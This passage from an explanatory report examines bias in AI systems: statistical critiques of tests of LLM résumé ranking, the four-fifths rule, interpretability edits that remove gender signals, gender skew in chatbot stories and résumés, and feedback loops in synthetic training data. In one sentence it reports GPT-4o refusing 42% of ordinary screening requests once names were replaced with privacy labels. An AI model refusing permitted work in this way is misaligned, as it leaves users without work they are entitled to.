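| Financial analyst | 0.0000 | 0.2034 |
| HR specialist | 0.0000 | 0.0617 |
| Retail manager | 0.2229 | 0.6654 |
| Software engineer | 0.4736 | 0.1658 |

Only two of the eight results clearly differ from chance, but those two do so beyond reasonable doubt, so Lerner overstates the results in her table when she writes in her subtitle that ChatGPT "isn't racist". She also writes that Bloomberg's data contains no evidence of racial bias, although the table marks GPT-3.5 as racially biased for two jobs. The test can't separate race from gender because it compares all eight groups at once. For the HR job, some or even most of the difference could be between men and women.

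A high p-value doesn't show that a model is fair either. Lerner acknowledges in a footnote that 10,000 rankings might reveal differences that 1,000 can't.

### The four-fifths rule

Bloomberg judged its results by their size, using the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for spotting possible job discrimination. The rule compares how often each group succeeds:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

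A ratio below 0.8 suggests that the selection method may be harming the group. Fortune (2026) explains that the rule is meant to apply to each position separately. If an auditor combined the results for two jobs, a model that favoured women for HR and men for engineering could look balanced.

Such measures have legal weight in the United States. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers.

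An auditor needs to know both how large a difference in selection rates is, which the four-fifths rule measures, and whether it would probably appear again, which a p-value helps judge. If an employer picks two of ten men and one of ten women, the impact ratio is 0.5, which fails the four-fifths rule, but one different decision would have made the rates equal. If it picks 50% of a million men and 49% of a million women, chance can't explain the gap, but the ratio is 0.98, which easily passes.

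With eight groups, the rule also produces many false positives. In 1,000 random rankings, the luckiest group will typically come first about 140 times and the unluckiest about 110, a ratio of less than 0.8. A ranker that chose at random would fail the test for at least one group about two times in three, so failing it is weak evidence of bias by itself in an experiment of this size.

Comparing all the men with all the women largely avoids this problem. A random ranker would put each group first about 500 times and would produce a ratio below 0.8 less than once in 2,000 attempts.

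### The software engineering figures

Bloomberg's most quoted result, about software engineers, is hard to reconcile with Lerner's calculation. In 1,000 fair rankings, each group would be expected to come first 125 times, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.125 × 0.875), or about 10. Black women's names came first 11% of the time, or about 110 times, which is within the range expected by chance.

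But Bloomberg also said this group ranked first "36% less frequently than the best-performing group". The best group's rate would then be 11% / 0.64, or about 17%. That is 172 first places in 1,000, more than four standard deviations above the number expected from an unbiased ranker.

Lerner's test adds up (count − 125)² / 125 over the eight groups, and a total above 14.1 gives a p-value below 0.05. A group with 172 first places contributes 17.7 on its own, so the result would be significant whatever happened to the other seven. Yet Lerner reports 0.4736 for GPT-3.5 and a non-significant value for GPT-4. (For GPT-4 she gives 0.2442 in the text and 0.1658 in the table, another sign that someone should check the figures.)

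A wording error would explain the conflict. If the best group's rate was 36% higher than Black women's 11%, it was about 15%, and counts of 150 and 110 fit Lerner's p-values easily. Black women's names would then have come first 27% less often than the best group's, not 36%. The ratio would still be below four-fifths, but an unbiased ranker would often produce a ratio that low. Bloomberg's public data includes the count for each group, so dividing Black women's count by the best group's would show which figure is right.

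Lerner says she asked Bloomberg to clarify its findings before she published, and says she would retract her criticism if she had misunderstood them. Her article doesn't include a reply.

### Testing men against women

Lerner didn't compare men with women, and a test of eight groups can miss a gender difference. If each of the four groups of women came first 138 times and each group of men 112 times, Lerner's method would give a p-value of about 0.15, which looks like chance. But directly comparing the women's 552 first places with the men's 448 would give a p-value of about 0.001.

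Her figures limit the possible size of the gender differences. For the retail job, a p-value of 0.2229 corresponds to a total of about 9.4, so men's names must have come first at least 45% of the time. The minimum for GPT-4 is slightly higher. If Lerner's calculation is correct, "seldom" is much too strong for retail. GPT may have preferred women's names, but by at most about 55 to 45, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

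The HR result is much stronger, at least for GPT-3.5, so Bloomberg's finding that the model followed gender stereotypes rests mainly on one job and one advert. Repeating the test with several adverts for each job, and with more jobs held mostly by women or mostly by men, would show whether the pattern is general.

### GPT-3.5 in other tests

Bloomberg's investigation inspired *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), in which Armstrong, Liu and colleagues tested more jobs. They gave GPT-3.5 one real résumé for each of ten occupations, from mechanical engineer (8.5% women in the United States) to administrative assistant (92.5%). They tried each résumé with 32 names chosen to sound about equally working class or middle class. For each combination, they asked for a score from 1 to 100 and repeated the test 50 times. GPT-3.5 gave résumés with women's names lower scores in jobs where most workers are men.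 The differences were modest, but they support Bloomberg's conclusion that the bias depends on the job.

Other tests of GPT-3.5 have produced conflicting results. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises an experiment by An and colleagues that used about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned qualifications. Gao and colleagues used more than 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to phone each applicant.

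| Test of GPT-3.5 | What the model had to do | Result by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Rank eight candidates | Women's names preferred for HR |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Score one candidate from 1 to 100 | Women lower in male-majority jobs |
| An and colleagues, in VoxDev | Score one candidate from 0 to 100 | Women 0.45 points higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to a phone call | Men's success rate 1.92 points higher |

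An and colleagues found the preference for women in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, which directly contradicts *The Silicon Ceiling*. The two studies may have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, and *The Silicon Ceiling* used only one résumé per job, so a quirk in that résumé could affect the job's result. The form of the question probably matters too. In Gao's test, GPT-3.5 approved 91% of applicants, so the results depended on which of the weakest candidates it rejected, whereas Bloomberg recorded only the top-ranked candidate.

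Small differences in score can still change who advances. VoxDev estimates that if an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, GPT-3.5's scores would raise White women's chances of advancing by 1.4 percentage points and Black women's by 1.7, and lower Black men's by 1.4. Grouping all men together would hide the disadvantage to Black men.

A University of Washington study from October 2024 found an even sharper contrast between Black men and Black women. The university's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes the systems as large language models. GeekWire explains that they were embedding models built on work by Salesforce, Contextual AI and Mistral. Like CLIP, these models produce embeddings rather than a chatbot's written replies, and software can rank résumés by how close their embeddings are to the job advert's.

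The tools did not prefer men among Black applicants. HR Dive reported that they favoured Black women's names in 67% of cases and Black men's in 15%, whereas GeekWire's headline reported an overwhelming preference for white and male candidates.

These systems may also be unstable in general. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* found that the output of such models could change about as much after edits unrelated to demographics as after a change of race or gender. A good audit should therefore include some harmless edits to show how much the ranking moves anyway.

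### Newer models often prefer women

Most tests of models released since 2024 have found a preference for women's names. Rozado's is the most similar to Bloomberg's because it required the models to choose between candidates. Rozado gave each of 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, with a man's name on one CV and a woman's on the other, then repeated each pair with the names swapped. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Every model favored women overall, and the combined results favored women in every profession, though the difference for carpenters could have been due to chance.

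Some stereotyping remained. The larger the share of women in a US profession, the more often the models chose the woman, with a moderate correlation of 0.48. Bloomberg's HR result fits this pattern. But the newer models preferred women in almost every profession, and only the strength of the preference varied, which doesn't fit Bloomberg's suggestion that the preferred gender changes with the job.

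When Rozado asked the same models to score each CV separately, the gap nearly vanished, and no single model showed a significant difference. A model could therefore give men and women almost equal average scores but choose men only 76% as often as women when comparing two finalists, which would fail the four-fifths rule. However, Rozado's CVs were synthetic and closely matched, and a name may matter less when one candidate is clearly better.

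Gao and colleagues tested 13 models for gender bias, using 48,048 pairs of applicants for each. Only GPT-3.5 significantly favoured men. Ten of the 12 newer models favoured women, mostly by less than one percentage point. The largest gap was in Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, which favoured women by 5.8 points. It accepted about 25% of applicants overall, which implies success rates of roughly 28% for women and 22% for men. The ratio between those rates is 0.79, so the model narrowly fails the four-fifths rule, with men as the disadvantaged group. All the other models, including GPT-3.5, pass comfortably.

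Gao and colleagues describe a shift from a preference for men in earlier models to a preference for women in later ones. The later preference is well supported, but the evidence for the earlier one comes only from GPT-3.5, and An and colleagues found the opposite in that model.

Two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no overall gap. But the applicant's name still changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer in 3,422 pairs, about 7% of the total. Men won 1,738 of those pairs and women 1,684, so the differences cancelled out.

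A model's result can also change with the task. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score candidates in Japanese for jobs at Japanese companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured women, while Llama 3.3 70B, which had slightly favoured women in Gao's test, showed no significant preference. Across the five models, women scored an average of 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale, and their lead was similar for secretaries, nurses, doctors and finance managers.

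Other results vary by model or by the question asked. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found some bias in every model tested, but its size and direction varied considerably. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models on both hiring and pay. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The overall pay gap was under three cents in the dollar.

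The usual explanation for the preference for women is that developers overcorrected. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a slight preference for women and suggests that it may come from the later stage of training, in which developers try to remove biases that a model learned from its text. This is plausible because models from different companies show the same preference, but it remains a hypothesis. Comparing the same model before and after that stage would test it.

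### How a name carries gender into a model

A résumé seldom states the applicant's gender, but a language model was trained on many sentences in which "Katie" goes with "she" and "Gregory" with "he". These names change the numbers inside the network, which influence everything the model writes next, including a "yes" or "no". The cue can be quite subtle. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave every candidate the surname Sato and chose Japanese given names by their last sound and last written character, which together strongly indicate gender.

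Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, located this signal in four open models. They recorded the models' internal numbers while they read texts about men and texts about women, and averaged each set. The difference between the two averages gives a gender direction, u. At every step they then moved the model's internal state, v, to the midpoint between the male and female averages, b:

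new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v · u measures how far the state lies along the gender direction. The edited model still processes the name, but the state's position along that direction no longer depends on whether the name is a man's or a woman's. Karvonen and Marks did the same for race. Together, the edits cut the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below one. Because the bias mostly disappeared when they changed the internal signal, that signal must have caused much of it.

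Telling a model to ignore gender is less reliable. Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions worked in simple tests but often failed when the tests included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences by race or gender then reached 12 points, always in favour of women and Black applicants, although the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. Removing the phrases that praised diversity from Meta's company description made little difference. In the Japanese test, an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender barely changed the preference for women.

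Removing the name worked far better in that test because the man's and the woman's résumés were otherwise identical, so without names the model received the same text twice. Real résumés contain other clues. Kyra Wilson, one of the University of Washington researchers, told GeekWire that software can infer identity from a person's education, home city and choice of words. A women's college or a women's football team would reveal gender just as clearly as a first name.

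Removing names can also cause practical problems. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a privacy label, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests.

A name can suggest race, age and social class as well as gender, which complicates all of these tests. The models have also seen some names far more often than others. Bloomberg used 100 names per group, so one odd name is unlikely to have driven the result, but a difference shared across a whole group of names could still have affected it. Including any name at all can also change the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that one version of Gemini gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the résumé had a name, whether a man's or a woman's.

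Employers can't find the bias by reading a model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The bias showed up only because the researchers had submitted the same résumé more than once.

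## Women and men in stories and résumés written by chatbots

In 2026, researchers at the University of Washington found that leading language models often refer to talking animals in stories without a gender, as "the bear" or "it". When the models gave an animal a gender, it was male 95% of the time.

### Talking animals

For *Neutrality Bites* (2026), Finkley, Li and Walsh asked six models to write up to three sentences continuing a line in which an animal says "I must go to the river". They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the models' temperature setting, and ran each combination 50 times, which produced 23,800 stories. They then used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

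The table shows the results as percentages of stories, next to the results from 1,327 people who continued almost the same line. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out animals without a gender.

| Writer | "It", "they" or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1% |
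| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 5% |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25% |

Only 513 of the stories had a female lead, and roughly half of those were about cats. Eight of the 3,400 bears were female. In a hand check of 200 stories, the labelling software found every female animal but sometimes marked others as female, so the true share may be even lower.

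Temperature and destination made little difference overall. At a temperature of 1, the software samples words using the model's own probabilities, so the skew must already be in those probabilities.

The university's press office announced the study in August with *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). However, the prompt never mentioned children, and the researchers didn't test Gemini Storybook, the Google product for illustrated children's stories that the announcement gives as an example. Avoiding "he" and "she" is also easy in a three-sentence reply but awkward over ten pages, so a full-length story might have fewer gender-neutral animals.

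Walsh had already counted the animals in about 300 popular picture books, roughly 30 per decade since 1950, for The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025). Of more than 800 characters, 66.1% were "he" and 31.3% "she". That count left out animals known only by a name, so the fairest comparison is between animals with a stated gender. Females made up 32% of these animals in the books, 25% in the stories people wrote and 5% in the stories models wrote.

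The people who wrote stories were volunteers from The Pudding's readership, so they don't represent the public. They also wrote only about the river. Finkley and colleagues say the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal, but that figure includes the models' stories about all four destinations. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so the difference is closer to five times. Male animals were also less common in the models' river stories (31.6%) than in people's (39.8%).

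### People with jobs

Stories about human workers can have the opposite skew. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) tested ten models on 106 occupations. At least 80% of the stories had female characters in 35 of the occupations and male characters in only five. Every model produced fewer men than would be expected from either American labour statistics or people's ratings of how male each job seems.

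The imbalance was much smaller in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), which covered 25 occupations. The shares of women and men differed by about two percentage points, though women were more often the majority in the unbalanced occupations. With a method meant to reduce bias, Claude produced 12 women and 12 men in 21 of the 25 occupations. Choosing each character's gender by coin toss would give an exact tie only about 16% of the time, so the method or the model must have been balancing gender across the stories.

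That is close to what Finkley and colleagues recommend. They want developers to spread characters more evenly across genders instead of avoiding gender. Claude's result suggests that this is possible, at least for jobs.

They chose animals partly because they suspected that developers had already adjusted their models for stories about doctors and flight attendants. The difference between the animal stories and the worker stories fits that suspicion. An audit that only covers chatbot stories about occupations could therefore miss a shortage of female characters elsewhere.

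### Plans for men and feelings for women

In *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, an opinion article for the South African news site Daily Maverick, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) wrote that women had less to do than men in stories by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Men got plans and futures, while women got emotions and relationships.

According to the full study, *Insidious by Design* (2026), 96 prompts asked for stories and 16 asked about economic development, although the article's summary refers to all 112 as story prompts. McKenna and Tshuma gave each chatbot two openings, one in which someone gets out of bed and one in which someone collects a school-leaving certificate. They used 12 names, including their own, chosen to suggest different genders and ethnic groups.

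ChatGPT's story about Schalk, a character with an Afrikaner man's name, included a timetable in which he would thank his teachers, register early for university and join the engineering society. In Grok's story, which was built around a text message from a former lover, Nompilo Tshuma woke with a "familiar weight in her chest". In nearly all the stories, whatever the main character's race, fathers were stoic and smelled of engine oil, and mothers cried and embraced people.

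Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Nompilo's story seems to begin with her getting out of bed and Schalk's with him collecting his certificate, and anyone collecting a certificate is more likely to talk about university. The characters also differ in race, not only gender. All three Afrikaner names belong to men, and Mthokozisi Sithole, a Zulu man in one of ChatGPT's stories, has hopes and a notebook but, unlike Schalk, no timetable.

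The sample is also small. Only three of the 12 names are clearly women's, which leaves 24 stories about women. McKenna and Tshuma published no count of how many of those women had career plans, and with so few stories, chance alone could have moved the share by about 20 percentage points either way. They also knew each character's name as they read, which could have influenced what they noticed. They call their findings "analytically suggestive rather than definitive", but the article's summary leaves out this caution.

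Reading a small sample closely can still reveal patterns that nobody had thought to count. A pronoun count, for example, wouldn't show that the stories repeatedly put fathers in sheds. This pattern appears in stories from several companies' chatbots, which is a good reason to look for it in a larger sample. To measure the difference, researchers could write a checklist of plans, jobs and feelings in advance, generate several hundred stories from matched names, and have them scored by readers who see neither names nor pronouns.

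The study also shows how much a user's account can affect the story. In ChatGPT's first version, the character Sioux McKenna had a New York apartment overlooking Central Park, a recurring dream about a mysterious man and a text message arranging a secret meeting. When the real McKenna logged in to her own account and repeated the prompt, the character became a South African education researcher drinking rooibos tea.

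An older study, by van Niekerk and colleagues for UNESCO in 2024, found similar themes in GPT-2, ChatGPT and Llama 2, Meta's model at the time. One of the models described women in domestic roles four times as often as men, according to Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024). The models associated women with words such as "home" and "children", and men's names with "salary" and "career". Companies have since replaced all three models, so these results are not a guide to current chatbots.

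More formal writing may leave less room for such differences. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* used paired prompts to compare letters for men and women applying to train as orthopaedic surgeons. It found no significant difference in length or in broad measures of language. The letters differed slightly in some kinds of words, including pronouns and words about helping others, but it isn't clear that anyone reading applications would notice.

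### Younger women in ChatGPT's résumés

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), a study in *Nature*, measured how a chatbot describes men and women. The study began with nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Women in them consistently looked younger than men and, where true ages were known, were younger. Among celebrities, the average gap was 6.5 years on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia. American census data shows no clear age difference between women and men in the workforce as a whole.

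They then had GPT-4o mini, one of the models behind ChatGPT, write résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. They used 16 women's names and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age, and asked for 20 résumés for each name and job:

54 × 32 × 20 = 34,560 résumés

Within the same occupation, the women were on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. When Guilbeault and colleagues gave no name and let the model invent the applicant and state a gender, the men were still 1.3 years older, so the age gap doesn't depend on the chosen names.

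The researchers also generated 2,700 résumés with neither a name nor a gender in the prompt. Compared with the applicants in these résumés, women were younger and less experienced, and men were older and more experienced. The model therefore shifted age and experience for both genders, rather than using a man as the standard applicant and making only women younger.

The age gap is slightly smaller than the average gap in any of the four image generators in *Strike a POSE*. The overall census comparison is a limited check on whether the gap is realistic, because the census doesn't publish ages by gender for individual occupations. Women may really be younger than men in a profession they entered recently.

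Guilbeault and colleagues next asked the model to score the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. Stanford University (2025) says in its summary of the study that this happened "even when based on the same initial information". The original prompts did contain the same information, but the model was scoring résumés it had written itself, and these differed in more than the name. The tests that submit identical résumés under different names are better evidence of bias in judging applicants, and most of them found that newer models prefer women.

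The differences in score were also small. With job and name held constant, each extra year of age added about 0.04 points, so the average age gap of 1.6 years changed the score by less than a tenth of a point. The effect of age differed between men and women by about 0.04 points a year, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Among young applicants, the model scored women higher than men.

A real applicant knows when she graduated and can correct the date. Details she might not check, such as how senior a draft makes her sound, are a greater risk, but Guilbeault and colleagues measured only age, graduation date and experience.

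### Which explanations researchers have tested

The best-supported explanation for gender bias in language models is that they learn associations between words from their training text. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he".

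Language models also link gender with age. Guilbeault and colleagues used GPT-2's internal numbers to place 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", on two scales, one from female to male and the other from young to old. Words with more male associations also tended to have older ones, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed the same pattern.

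A correlation like this doesn't prove that the text caused the bias, but two experiments tested that by changing the text and training models on it. *Pythia* (2023) repeated the last 7% or 21% of several models' training with the gendered pronouns swapped. Measured bias fell in models of every size and reversed in the largest one. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned professions stereotyped as male or female, and bias fell for both kinds.

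Both experiments measured bias with test sentences such as this invented one: "The engineer thanked the receptionist because she had found the plans." The pronoun refers to the receptionist, and it still would if "she" became "he". A model with a stereotype gets the first version right more often, so researchers can calculate

bias = accuracy on stereotyped sentences − accuracy on reversed sentences

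These results show that training text causes at least part of the link between jobs and pronouns. But the researchers tested models that only continue text and hadn't been trained on human preferences. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on the plots of a chatbot's stories or the ages in its résumés. Guilbeault and colleagues leave the cause of the age gap open. They suggest that the mostly male makeup of Reddit and Wikipedia contributors may matter, and that text from a more balanced group might help, but they didn't test either idea.

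Another explanation is that writers treat a character as male unless something suggests otherwise, and models copy the habit. The Pudding says this habit is "perhaps" why female animals are scarce in books. It also cites "The Three Bears Are All Boys", a 1987 study of how mothers labelled picture-book characters of no stated gender.

The models' animal stories fit this explanation. Cats are more often female than male in the picture books, yet GPT-5.1 made 14.7% of its cats male and only 7% female. But the evidence is indirect, and the habit can't apply to every kind of character, since women are common in chatbots' stories about workers. Researchers could test the explanation by changing "he" to "she" for some of the animals in a model's training text and repeating the river prompt.

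Finkley and colleagues suspect that, in the later stage of training, developers taught their models to use neutral wording to avoid bias, and that this removed female characters without removing the preference for male ones. This is the least tested explanation. Walsh told UW News that it is "our hypothesis", because outsiders can't see how companies train most of these models.

Even if the hypothesis is right, neutral wording can explain only part of the shortage. People gave the animal a gender in 53.2% of their river stories, and the models did so in 34.4%. If the models had kept people's ratio of male to female animals and simply used more neutral wording, the female share would have been

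13.4% × (34.4 / 53.2) ≈ 8.7%

The actual share was 2.8%. More than half of the shortfall therefore comes from the models using "he" rather than "she" more often than people do. Differences between the models support this. GPT-5.1 used neutral wording less often than people did, yet only 1.8% of its animals were female. OLMo3, the most neutral model, had the most balanced ratio of male to female animals.

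The models usually gave no gender to birds and cats, the two animals that Finkley and colleagues describe as the most feminine in people's stories. In the models' river stories, 98.7% of birds and 88.6% of cats had no gender, compared with 64.2% and 52.7% in people's. The models gave dogs a gender more often than people did, and usually made them male.

Ordinary English could also account for much of the neutral wording, since people often call an animal "it". Training in inclusive language would more likely have taught the models to write "they", which the models almost never used for a single animal. GPT-4o made 40.2% of its animals male and GPT-5.1 made 65.2%, although both models come from the same company. Finkley and colleagues take this as a sign that later training matters, but acknowledge that different training text or a different design could also be responsible.

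Researchers could test this with OLMo3, because it is open source. They could give the same prompts to versions from before and after the later training. If the hypothesis is right, the earlier version should write "he" and "she" more often, and the later one should write "it" instead.

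## Whether biased outputs change people and later models

Journalists covering skewed pictures often claim that the pictures shape what viewers believe and make future models more biased. Experiments support the first claim, though only for small effects over short periods. Results on the second are mixed.

### What AI-generated managers did to viewers' guesses

Psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested whether biased AI images change people's judgements in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They recruited 100 people online and showed them six faces at a time, one man and one woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black). In each of 100 rounds, participants clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then looked at Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, who were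 mostly White men. These appeared in 100 sets of three, with each set shown for 1.5 seconds. The other half looked at abstract fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task.

| Face chosen as financial manager | AI pictures: before | AI pictures: after | Fractals: before | Fractals: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| Asian or Black man | 21.3% | 20.2% | 20.8% | 20.5% |
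| Any woman | 46.3% | 41.6% | 50.8% | 52.2% |

The share of choices that went to White men rose by about seven percentage points more in the first group than in the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 13 points. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.46, just under half a standard deviation. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

The shift involved race as well as gender. White women lost only half a point, while Asian women lost three.

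The comparison group saw no managers, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the skew in the pictures. A third group that saw a balanced set of managers would have helped. Participants also knew that they were looking at AI-generated financial managers, and they answered the same question before and right after seeing them. Some may have guessed what the researchers wanted to find, or treated the pictures as information about the job.

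Labeling answers as AI-generated may also make people more likely to adopt their bias. In a separate experiment, participants judged whether groups of faces looked sad or happy and then saw a biased program's answers. They picked up less of its bias when Glickman and Sharot told them the answers came from a person.

The participants looked at the managers for two and a half minutes in total, and nobody retested them later. Glickman and Sharot say it is still unclear how long the effect lasts.

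### Searching for pictures of real people

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, describes a larger experiment that used Google's search results instead of AI pictures. In it, 423 Americans each looked up 22 occupations. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture of each occupation, and another searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they associated with the occupation, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

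Ratings in the picture group were on average 0.06 further from neutral than in either of the other groups, or 6% of the distance from the middle of the scale to one end. The difference was much larger for some occupations. People who had searched for pictures rated "model" at −0.62, compared with −0.32 among people who had searched for text.

The participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed a stronger bias than the control group both straight after the searches and three days later. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results "suggestive", partly because researchers disagree about how reliable such tests are.

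A less careful summary from Stanford University (2024) says that searching for images rather than text also increased bias on this test, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.09). The three-day result applies only to the implicit test, so it doesn't show that changes in people's stated beliefs about occupations lasted.

This experiment compared pictures with text, so it also had no group that saw balanced pictures. Random assignment still makes it good evidence that a few minutes of image searching can strengthen gender associations. A later experiment by the same team, with 459 participants, found that searching for pictures of occupations also strengthened beliefs linking gender with age.

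Heather Hiles, chair of Black Girls Code, told Bloomberg that people learn from "not seeing themselves that maybe they don't belong". This is the most serious version of the claim that biased outputs change people, and neither kind of experiment tests it. Testing it would mean following people's ambitions and careers for years. Long exposure could have a larger effect than a few minutes of viewing, or real colleagues and teachers could largely cancel out the effect.

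### The snowball argument

Near the end of its 2023 article, Bloomberg warned that generated pictures could return as training data and create "a snowball effect of compounding bias". It also reported a prediction that as much as 90% of online content could be artificial within a few years. The argument has four steps:

1. People publish generated pictures online.
2. Developers collect them along with ordinary photographs.
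3. A new model learns from the mixture, in which women are rarer than in the photographs alone.
4. The new model draws even fewer women, people publish those pictures, and the process repeats.

Bloomberg said only that this could happen, but others have been more definite. Aylin Caliskan, who co-wrote the study of sexualisation by nationality, told the University of Washington (2023) that generated pictures "end up in the training data sets of future AI models". The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists this feedback among four mechanisms that "recur wherever AI systems make decisions about people". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about synthetic training text, adding that each round compounds the last.

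### When the skew grows

The third step works only if the old model generated a smaller share of women than its training data contained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women are 30% of the engineers in photographs, and that half of each new model's training pictures come from the previous model. If every model matches its training data, the generated half is also 30% women, and the mixture stays at 30% however many times the process repeats.

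Now suppose that each model draws five percentage points fewer women than its training pictures contain. (That is close to the average Seshadri and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with matched captions.)

| Model | Women in its training pictures | Women it draws |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 25% |
| Second | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Third | 26.3% | 21.3% |
| Fourth | 25.6% | 20.6% |
| After many rounds | 25% | 20% |

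The skew grows, but by less each time, because the photographs keep pulling the mixture back towards 30%. The final shortfall is the five points divided by the share of human-made pictures:

5 / 0.5 = 10 points

If 80% of the pictures were synthetic, the shortfall would be 25 points and 5% of the engineers would be women. At 90%, there would eventually be no women among them. The outcome depends on how much each model exaggerates and how much human-made material remains.

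Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a general version of this. If each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, and the model never exaggerates its training data by more than δ, the total amplification is at most

(m + k) / m × δ

This holds for any number of rounds, provided that δ doesn't grow as the collection does.

Many photographs of women mechanics are captioned "female mechanic" rather than just "mechanic". If users publish generated pictures of mechanics with the plain caption, women will make up about the same share of them as of the photographs already captioned "mechanic". The next model's response to "a mechanic" would then hardly change, although women would become rarer among all pictures of mechanics.

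How a model selects its answers also affects whether it exaggerates bias in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of indistinguishable photographs of female health workers, two thirds of whom are nurses and one third doctors. A program that always picks the likelier label will label them all as nurses, and the next program will learn from those labels. Choosing labels at random in the original proportions would preserve the two-to-one ratio.

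They then tested such a loop on a program that labels the activities and people in photographs. For a group of activities in which 70% of the people were women, the first program labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds of feedback, the figure was 97% when the program supplied four fifths of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Feedback made the skew worse, but 20 of the 27 percentage points of exaggeration were there before it began. In another test, the first program hardly exaggerated how many pictures showed dogs, and 90 rounds of feedback added less than one percentage point.

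Image generators sample from possible pictures instead of always choosing the most likely one. This should make them more stable than the labelling program, although guidance can still exaggerate a majority.

### Training on generated pictures

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then 100% of the photographs in two image collections with Stable Diffusion pictures made from the photographs' captions. They trained a version of CLIP on one collection and two captioning programs on the other, then measured bias by gender, age, ethnicity and skin tone.

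The results were mixed. In one test of CLIP, as the share of generated pictures rose, the gap in how well it found pictures of men and women shrank, while the gap between age groups widened. About half of the CLIP results showed no clear pattern. In the captioning programs, gender bias rose and fell without a trend. One program's score rose from 3.6 with photographs alone to 7.6 with 20% generated pictures, then fell to 2.2 with generated pictures alone. Skin-tone bias increased in the other program.

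Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why gender bias didn't grow consistently. The photographs were already skewed, with more than twice as many pictures of men as of women in one set, so the generated pictures may have added little bias. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in groups, which may have kept the new models from learning about gender. If blurring was the reason, bias could grow more consistently with better generators.

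Another likely reason is that captions mentioning a woman would nearly always have produced a woman again, so women could be replaced with men in fewer of the images. This can happen much more often when people publish pictures made from prompts like "an engineer", which don't specify gender.

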